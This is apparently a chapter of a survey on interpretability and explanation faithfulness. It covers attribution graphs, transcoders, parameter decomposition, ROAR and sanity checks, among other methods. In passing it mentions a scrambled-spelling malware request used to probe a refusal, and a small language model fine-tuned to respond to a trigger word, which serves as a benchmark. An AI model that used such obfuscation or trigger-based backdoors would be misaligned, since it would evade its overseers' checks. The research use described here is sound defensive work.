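Before step 2, the replacement is a global surrogate with modest fidelity. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of tests. The tests used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out easy cases. After step 2, the outputs match perfectly on the chosen prompt, but only because the error terms make up every difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

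A better measure, the replacement score, is how much of the influence on the output the graph traces back to the prompt's own tokens. It is 0.78 in the simple Dallas graph above. For a real example, in which the model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the score was 0.61, or 0.37 with transcoders trained separately for each layer. A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit when features account for most of a node's input, even if the graph can't trace those features back to the prompt. Completeness for the same prompt was 0.80, or 0.78 with the per-layer transcoders.

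Pruning lowers completeness further. For a prompt about the acronym of an invented organisation, the figures were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read leaves out a good deal of the model's computation, and for some prompts it shows almost none. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, refused a request for malware that Ameisen and colleagues had written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

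An attribution graph also predicts what happens if someone changes a feature's activity. To test this, researchers switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how later features changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72. Part of this agreement is probably built in, because with attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on another follows from the same weights that produced the arrow between them. Only the indirect effects really test the graph.

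In the detailed case studies, changing the features usually had the effects that the graphs suggested, but these tests were coarse. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers reversed its activity or pushed it further. They typically changed whole groups of features at once, at the layers where the effect was largest. The results are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

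One of the clearest cases is Haiku's addition of 36 and 59. One path in the graph computes the last digit of the sum, and others estimate its size. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The sum stayed in the nineties, and its last digit became that of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the particular numbers.

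Errors also grow from layer to layer. The researchers made the same change inside the original model and its replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The gap widened considerably over further layers, and the replacement was much less accurate about the size of the response than about its direction. Larger transcoders did slightly worse. An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore better supported than a chain of arrows through the whole network.

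### Labelling many graphs

A person may need one or two hours to annotate one graph, which makes it hard to compare hundreds of them. Patel and colleagues instead used GPT-5 mini, a language model, to annotate graphs. The model first describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, and merges or removes groups. Annotating a graph of about 80 nodes costs three to six cents, and one of about 585 nodes around 60 cents.

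They compared the automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model saw a group's description and had to pick which five of ten texts activated the group's features. It was right about 82% of the time for both the human groups and automatic groups of similar size. In another, it had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group, and it was right 81–83% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. This second test favours the automatic method because that method groups features by their descriptions, whereas people may group them by their role in the graph.

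The more useful result comes from 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The method found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of the 100 graphs. It missed features that were present in two others, and the remaining pruned graph had none. Switching off the groups it found lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it. This is decent evidence that Gemma-2-2B generally uses the state or country as a middle step on such questions. That conclusion combines 100 local explanations, much as one might combine explanations of an ordinary classifier's decisions.

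The labels can be too coarse. For arithmetic, they left out structure that earlier work had found. The method also does not use the arrows or the position of each feature in the network. In a trial, a second language model's ratings narrowed 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences down to ten for human review, and two of those proved interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water.

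### Connections that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph is local because the attention patterns, the active features and the error terms all come from one prompt. A different prompt can change any of them. But the transcoder's own weights stay the same, so Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read those directly. For features s and t, the prompt-independent or *virtual* weight is

Vₛₜ = (Σ dₛ,ₗ) · eₜ,

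where dₛ,ₗ is what s writes to the MLP output at layer l, eₜ is the direction that t reads, and the sum runs over the layers from s up to the one just before t. On any prompt, s adds Vₛₜ times its activity to the input of t, plus whatever travels through attention.

Many large virtual weights turned out to be meaningless. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and almost every pair has some weight between them. If two features are never active on the same text, the weight between them has no effect. The paper calls this interference. For a feature that makes the model name a game, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Some of these connections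 might still have an effect on rare texts. As with the impossible loan applicants, the weights describe combinations that may never occur.

One repair multiplies each virtual weight by how active s tends to be when t is active:

corrected weight = Vₛₜ · E[aₛ·aₜ] / E[aₜ],

where E is the average over many texts. A weight of 10 between features that never occur together becomes 0. A weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if the first feature has an average activity of 20 when the second is active. After this correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But as the example shows, the correction can also move tiny weights to the top of the list, so the ranking depends heavily on which features happen to occur together.

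The correction also hides suppression. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. When a prompt is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight between them is zero, however important the connection is. Attribution graphs also miss such connections because they show only active features. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

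The graph also doesn't explain attention. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that earlier word. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Virtual weights leave out attention entirely. Including it would require computing the weights through every possible head and explaining what each head attends to and when.

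The weights were much easier to interpret when the researchers limited themselves to addition. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feed into features for answers ending in 5, as do features for "a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8". This regional explanation worked partly because the researchers could check what every feature does on the entire region. There is no such complete list of cases for refusals or for questions about people.

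Even the features can be too narrow for a general account of the model. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders seem to make this worse by splitting broad features into narrower ones.

### One task, several circuits

Researchers often speak of "the circuit" for a task, as if the model solved every example in the same way. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on the prediction of indirect objects. Given "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", a model should continue with "Anna".

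The ACC++ method explains the attention that attribution graphs hold fixed. A head's attention from one token to another depends on a score x·Ω·y, where x and y are the two tokens' residual streams and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. ACC++ splits each stream into the contributions of earlier components, and Ω into separate channels. Every combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the signals with integrated gradients and removes them, most important first, until the attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced those signals. The removed signals form a contrastive reason for the head's attention, in the sense used for loan decisions, though not necessarily the smallest one. The method needs no transcoder and runs the model only once.

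The resulting circuits are fairly small. For this task in GPT-2 Small, they average 85 components and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for the method's predecessor. In Gemma-2-2B, the number of connections fell from about 7,100 to 215. A language model could describe 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small well enough to tell relevant texts from random ones, but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. This test is a low bar, and Franco's team intends it only to separate signal from noise.

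Franco and colleagues found that the circuits cluster by prompt format. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit depends strongly on the order of the two names, so swapping the names in "After Tom and Anna had lunch" can change it. Circuits in Pythia-160M, another small model, depend more on minor changes of wording. Heads receive different signals in different clusters, corresponding to different ways of identifying the right name. An average over all prompts would blend these mechanisms, just as partial dependence blends applicants helped by a steady salary with those hurt by it.

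The same task in four languages gave a more mixed result. The circuits used many of the same components in every language, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. More closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits. Whether the model has one circuit or several therefore depends partly on whether one compares the components or the signals between them.

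*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, August 2026) examines probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept such as toxicity from a model's internal numbers. It uses attribution graphs to trace the probe's score, rather than the next token's score, back through the model. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graph cut the probe's average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the next token's graph changed the token every time but barely changed the probe's score. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases.

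The probe graphs shared a core across prompts but varied outside it. The features that best predicted a probe's score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues take this as a sign of a stable mechanism, and contrast it with a 2026 paper in which Xi Chen and others found structurally different circuits for the same task.

A random feature is an easy baseline to beat, though, and the shared features may reflect the dataset more than the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was equally active for positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than the opinion in it. For toxicity, the core includes one feature that responds to insults about intelligence and another that responds to swear words and slurs. Any set of prompts containing such words would share these features.

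Small changes to a prompt also shift influence among the features in its graph, so a graph for one wording may not describe another. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word to the end of factual questions. In three small models, features sensitive to the extra word gained activity and influence, while those central to the reasoning lost some. Gemma-2-2B answered 24% of the original questions correctly, but only 16% when the added word was either neutral, such as "banana", or a strong insult. Most of these effects became smaller and statistically insignificant when models could answer freely instead of in one token, so the result may reflect the strict answer format more than ordinary use.

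### Splitting the weights into removable parts

Local explanations add up to a global one only if the parts they name keep the same meaning on every input. The worked model's two regional formulas, x1 + 2·x2 for fixed instalments and x1 − 2·x2 for flexible repayments, are both exact, but they don't combine. Adding their distinct parts, x1, 2·x2 and −2·x2, gives x1, which is wrong for every applicant. The parts x1 and 2·x2·x3 work for all applicants.

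Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to find parts of the second kind in a language model. They split the network's own weights and don't train a replacement for its MLPs. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces, and each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A separate network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token of a text. Training pursues several aims:

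- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any given text, and each of them on as few texts as possible.
- On each text, one can remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output much.

The last requirement is much stricter than requiring only that all the unneeded pieces can be removed together. Suppose two pieces add +3 and −3 to a score. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unneeded under the weaker test. Removing just one changes the score by 3, so both count as needed under the stricter test.

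The strict test also rules out a decomposition with one made-up piece for every training text, where each piece produces the right output only for its own text. Keeping only the matching piece would give the correct output for every text, but we would learn nothing from the pieces about how the network works. This decomposition fails the strict test because the output must also stay correct when the other pieces are left in, and they would spoil it.

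This is why it should be possible to combine the local accounts. If the pieces in S₁ explain the output for one text and those in S₂ explain it for another, the two sets together should give the right output for both. One could start with explanations of single texts, combine them into an account of some behaviour, such as closing brackets, and continue towards the whole network. The split of the worked model into x1, 2·x2 and −2·x2 fails at the first step.

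Testing every combination of removals would take too long, so training chooses some at random and uses an adversarial search to choose the others. The search adjusts how much of each unneeded piece to remove so that the output changes as much as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 pieces for each token, or about 2% of those in use. They measured quality by the loss on new text, where lower is better:

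| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute at which the original model had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random removal of unneeded pieces | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The losses differ only slightly, but small differences matter late in training. With random removals, the model performs only as well as the original did after about a quarter of its training.

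The pieces nevertheless have some advantages over transcoder features. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders used nearly all their available features, mostly by splitting existing ones. With each method's standard training, the pieces also gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained for the same objectives.

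The method can also split attention into pieces, whereas the graphs from Ameisen's team leave attention unexplained. Several heads in one layer attend mostly to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to an interaction between two pieces that extend across the heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect. Studying one head at a time could have missed this interaction.

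The strict requirement is the weak point. The researchers ran the adversarial search for longer and measured the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's. This divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a divergence of 0.83 means that the tokens the original model predicts become about 2.3 times less likely on average. At 3.84 they become about 46 times less likely, and by 160 steps the predictions are unrelated to the original ones. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces destroys the model's output.

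It is unclear how much this matters. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a determined search can exploit random noise in parts that hardly contribute, and a decomposition that ruled this out might have to reject good short explanations. They suggest asking which removals people would realistically make. Someone building a global account would combine the pieces needed for one text with those needed for others, and an adversarial search may rarely produce such combinations. A direct test would combine the pieces for many texts and check the output on each. For future training, Bushnaq and colleagues similarly propose aiming the adversarial search at pieces that other texts need.

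## Checking explanations against the model

Researchers check attribution graphs by changing features inside the network and seeing whether the output responds as the graph predicts. They can check attributions to input features by changing the input. Most of these tests remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure the effect on the output. The result depends heavily on how the features are removed, and a correct explanation can fail the test.

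### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test replaces an input's features with uninformative values, starting with the feature the attribution ranks highest, and records the model's score after each step. The score should fall quickly, so a small area under its curve is good. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. The score should rise quickly, so a large area is good. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two shorter versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing only the top few features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those.

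In the worked model, score = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the applicant (1, 1, 1) has a score of 3 and Shapley values of (1, 1, 1). If we remove features by redrawing them at random, we can compare the drop in her expected score with the sum of their Shapley values.

| Features redrawn | Total credit | Drop in expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 1 | 2 |
| Loan type | 1 | 2 |
| Employment and income | 2 | 3 |
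| Income and loan type | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

Redrawing income alone lowers her expected score by 2, although income's Shapley value is only 1. That value is still correct, because it averages income's effect over every order in which the features could be removed. LIME's coefficients in a very narrow neighbourhood, (1, 2, 2), match the drop from removing each feature alone. For income and loan type together, they add up to 4, but the real drop is 2. No three numbers can add up to the right drop in every row, because the model contains an interaction.

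Deletion and insertion tests use only the order in which an explanation ranks the features, but interactions between features also affect the results. This applicant's Shapley values are tied, so any order is consistent with them. Each step counts as one unit wide in the areas below.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, income, loan type | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 3.5 | 0, 1, 1, 3 | 3.5 |
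| Income, employment, loan type | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 2.5 |
| Income, loan type, employment | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 3.5 | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 3.5 |

The order with the best deletion score has the worst insertion score. It also ranks income first and loan type last, although the two are interchangeable for this applicant. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Here the result is 0 for every order, so the combined score can't be used to choose between them.

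### The choice of replacement

For images, people usually replace pixels with black, a blur, noise or an average colour. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) showed that this choice can decide which explanation method scores best, even for a linear model. For example, if the model's score is 3a + b and the input is a = 1, b = 5, replacing a with zero lowers the score by 3 and replacing b with zero lowers it by 5, so a good ranking puts b first. But adding the same random noise to either feature changes the score three times as much for a as for b, so a good ranking now puts a first. Integrated gradients and other methods that take account of a feature's value therefore do better when features are replaced with zero, while the plain gradient does better when noise is added.

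Picard and colleagues compared attribution methods on a standard image network, using 14,000 explanations and 11 kinds of filler to replace parts of the pictures. The deletion rankings depended heavily on the filler. The insertion rankings were more stable, but that stability is misleading. An insertion test begins with a picture made entirely of filler, and about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike anything in the training data. The network also confidently recognised objects in most of the pure-filler pictures, so the filler had not removed all the information. The researchers propose generating a filler for each network that leaves its last hidden layer inactive. They report that this gives a better compromise between removing information and keeping pictures natural.

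A random ranking makes a useful control. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) found that SHAP's insertion score, averaged over the paper's datasets, was lower than that of a random ranking. The test filled in missing values with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. SHAP may have filled them in very differently, so its low score could reflect that mismatch as much as SHAP itself.

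Some methods also have a built-in advantage. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that Value Zeroing, which measures how a language model's prediction changes when a feature is zeroed, should in theory do best in a deletion test that measures the same change. Similarly, SHAP automatically passes any test of whether the credits add up to the difference between the output and its average. Researchers now produce some attributions by optimising the insertion and deletion scores directly, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, so a high score for these attributions is no longer independent evidence. Such an attribution still identifies pixels that control the output when the others are replaced, but *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) objects that neither the insertion test nor the deletion test checks whether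 the network reaches that output through the same internal computation as before.

### Retraining after removal

If accuracy falls after one removes pixels, either the pixels were informative or the altered pictures confused the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

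1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further datasets with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better ranking.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the original network was right 76.68% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

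Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each setting. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. Both combine gradients from noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared by averaging their squares and VarGrad by taking their variance.

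However, ROAR tests a new network, which can use information that the old one ignored. Suppose the correct label always equals the first of two pixels, but a badly trained network uses only the second. The correct explanation of that network highlights the second pixel. Removing that pixel doesn't reduce a new network's accuracy, because the new network learns to use the first, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible ROAR score. An explanation that always highlights the first pixel gets the best possible score, even though it is wrong about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged a related problem, that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is removed.

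Song, Cha and Seo (2023, updated 2026) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring attribution maps usually improves their ROAR scores. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another simple filter improved it in 74. On ROAD, a later version of the test meant to fix some of ROAR's problems, blurring improved the average score in 78 comparisons and the other filter in 76.

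The shape of the removed area seems to explain this. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues compared removing scattered random pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same total size:

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy after scattered removal | Accuracy after removing a rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't recover a bird's head from the background. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. At least part of these two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of their maps. The finding that retraining matters is much better supported than the ranking of methods.

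### Randomising the network

An explanation of a trained network should change if one destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the saliency maps before and after. They also compared maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels, which memorised over 95% of the training set but did no better than chance on new images.

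Maps from gradients and from GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no network. This is strong evidence against using guided backpropagation to debug a network, even if its maps look convincing.

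Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But the ranking by signed attribution lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone who only looked at the maps could miss this change, because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which leaves the picture visible whatever the weights are.

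Passing a randomisation check is much weaker evidence than failing one, since an explanation made of random noise would change every time and therefore pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that noisy explanations tend to score well. It also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves some of the network's activity largely intact, so a faithful explanation should stay somewhat similar. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because its map highlighted the relevant object for the trained network but not for the random one.

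Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to a new method, SplitLRP, and found that randomising the last three layers barely changed the maps (rank correlation about 1.00). It traced this to signals that grow out of control as they pass back through the network. In a study of weather and climate models, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) added a useful control by also comparing the explanations of several random networks with one another. These were always more similar to each other than to the trained network's explanations. With this control, integrated gradients did fairly well.

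### Models with known mechanisms

In the tests so far, researchers infer from the output whether an explanation is right. They can also build a model whose mechanism they know and compare the explanation with that mechanism. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this with small hand-built networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. In one, features can conflict. For example, a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In another, a category determines the weight of a second feature, as the loan type does in the worked model.

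The table gives the average squared error of four methods, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Simple weighted sum | Conflicting features | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 |

All four methods explain the weighted sum correctly, but none is best at everything. Integrated gradients perform poorly on conflicts because a conflict can push the gradient to zero, and then neither feature receives any attribution. Kernel SHAP and the method in the second row both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them probably comes from how accurately each one estimates them.

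Errors in an explanation can also come from the software. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. For one of the networks, it should have given almost no credit to features that don't affect the probabilities, but its error was 62.9 with the default settings of a popular software library. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a correction at the wrong stage, and fixing this reduced the error to zero.

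They also fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. Ideally, an explanation would give the trigger word all the credit for that response. In the version that responded most reliably, removing one token at a time gave the trigger word 100% of the credit, sampled Shapley values 67%, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. In the less reliable version, no method gave it more than 8%. Integrated gradients may do badly because they move gradually from one token to another, and no text exists halfway between two words.

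These benchmarks still need a definition of the right answer. Lee and colleagues mostly derived their right answers by replacing features with a baseline value, usually 0. By that standard, the right answer for the applicant (1, 1, 1) would be (1, 2, 2), so her Shapley values would count as wrong.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) also measures what happens when one part of an input changes. Its images show artificial birds made of parts such as a beak and wings. Because the training set includes birds with missing parts, removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar picture, which solves much of the problem with deletion tests. The paper evaluates nine common explanation methods on images, time series and tables, and reports significant limitations.

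For tables, though, their right answer is the change in the output when a feature falls by one of 100 small steps. This is almost a gradient. Their example sums three curves,

½·sin(πx1/2) + ¼·sin(πx2/2) + ⅛·sin(πx3/2),

and assigns a positive label if the total is above 0.6. At x1 = 1, the first curve contributes 0.5 but is nearly flat. At x3 = 0.5, the third contributes only 0.09 but is still rising. If the network has learned this sum, one step down in x3 matters over 20 times as much as one step down in x1, so the benchmark treats x3 as far more important. A method that measures how much each feature contributed to the total would fail, although it correctly answers a different question.

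The model under test may not have learned the intended mechanism, so *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs each test twice, once on the true function and once on models trained on noisy samples from it. Errors in the first run must come from the explanation method, while errors in the second can also come from the model.

### When methods disagree

Someone explaining a real model usually has no known correct explanation to check against, and different methods may give different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared mostly about the top features, their order and their signs. Almost none compared the sizes of the attributions, since different methods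 use different scales.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For news articles, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important in each text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. On the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but the dataset has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three.

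The size of the units also mattered. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they explained predictions with patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which work on single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may disagree more as models become more complex because their explanations become wrong in different ways. But some methods disagree because they measure different things, as the gradient and the Shapley value did for the refused applicant's loan type. For the same reason, plain gradients often disagreed with integrated gradients on COMPAS, while integrated gradients agreed with the product of gradient and input.

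The researchers also showed pairs of explanations of a COMPAS prediction to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases that included it, and the product of gradient and input in only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when the goal is to learn whether a model does something unexpected.

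Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two measured fidelity or something similar. The study is often quoted as finding that 86% of people rely on arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, but that figure is based on only these 14 participants.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree. This could make a model easier to explain, but agreement alone doesn't make an explanation right. For example, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and Shapley values both give (1, 1, 1) for the approved applicant, and both understate the effect of redrawing only her income.

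### Testing a global explanation

Querying the model once can confirm that switching to fixed instalments would get the refused applicant her loan, but this shows little about anyone else. An applicant with irregular earnings would lose the loan by making the same change. A global claim covers both applicants, but testing it requires deciding which applicants to include and how much weight to give each kind.

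For a surrogate, the usual test is fidelity on held-out inputs, meaning inputs that played no part in building it. Suppose that 95% of the bank's applicants want fixed instalments, and that the surrogate is the rule "approve anyone with a steady salary and refuse everyone else". On 1,000 held-out applicants, it gives these results:

| Loan type | Applicants | Surrogate agrees with the worked model | Fidelity |
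|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instalments | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Flexible repayments | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The surrogate is wrong about every applicant who wants flexible repayments. Overall fidelity is the average of the groups' fidelities, weighted by group size, so a group that makes up 5% of applicants can lower it by at most five percentage points.

The bank should therefore measure fidelity separately for each group that matters, using enough cases from each. A random sample of 200 applicants would include about ten who want flexible repayments. If a surrogate agreed with the model on 80% of that group, there would be an 11% chance that it agreed on all ten. The bank can query the model about more such applicants, but it must first know which groups to check. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 760 groups defined by the values of two features, and some will have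 low fidelity in a sample by chance.

Descriptions of single neurons in a network are also global claims, and tests of them can have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examined the measures that researchers use to score how well a concept, such as "dog", describes when a neuron is active. It altered the labels that mark where the concept occurs, by leaving some out or adding extra ones, and checked whether each measure responded. These are some of the results for an image network:

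| Measure | Passed with missing labels | Passed with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of the neuron's active cases that have the label) | 97.1% | 0% |
| Precision (share of labelled cases in which the neuron is active) | 47.1% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy (share of all cases in which label and neuron agree) | 0% | 61.5% |
| F1 (a combination of precision and recall) | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| Correlation between label and activity | 100% | 99.9% |

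Accuracy, the measure most like overall fidelity, never passed when labels were missing. This is probably because most concepts are rare, so a description can miss many of their occurrences and still be right about nearly all images. Precision and recall each detect one kind of error, so a test of a global description needs both, or a measure that combines them.

Even a surrogate with high fidelity in every known group may fail when the population changes. If an advertising campaign led half of the bank's applicants to ask for flexible repayments, the fidelity of the salary rule would fall from 95% to 50%, even though neither the rule nor the model had changed. One can test for this by comparing the surrogate's predictions with the model's decisions for applicants from a different branch or a later year.

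Such a test can also reveal that a surrogate uses the wrong feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that fidelity measures only whether an explanation reproduces the output, not whether it reflects how the model works. In the earlier example where two columns record income type, a surrogate that uses one column has perfect fidelity to a model that uses the other. The mismatch appears only in data where the columns differ, for instance after one branch starts recording income differently.

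Average curves depend on the population in the same way. The partial dependence curve for income is flat when the two loan types are equally common, but when 95% of applicants want fixed instalments, it rises by 3.6 points between irregular earnings and a steady salary. Each curve is correct for its population, but neither shows that some applicants would lose four points by making that change.

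## Checking whether explanations help people

An explanation can match the model in every test and still not help the person who reads it. Researchers check whether explanations help by giving them to participants and measuring what the participants can do with them.

| Measure | What the participant does | What it mostly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's output for a new input | Knowledge of the whole model |
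| Counterfactual simulation | Sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after a change to the input | Knowledge of one case |
| Error spotting | Identifies wrong outputs, or cases the model will miss | Knowledge of one case for wrong outputs, of the whole model for missed cases |
| Calibrated reliance | Follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong | Both |
| Judged fairness | Rates how fair a decision or a model is | Either, depending on what the participant rates |

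Many studies just ask people whether they understand or trust the model, which measures how informed they feel.

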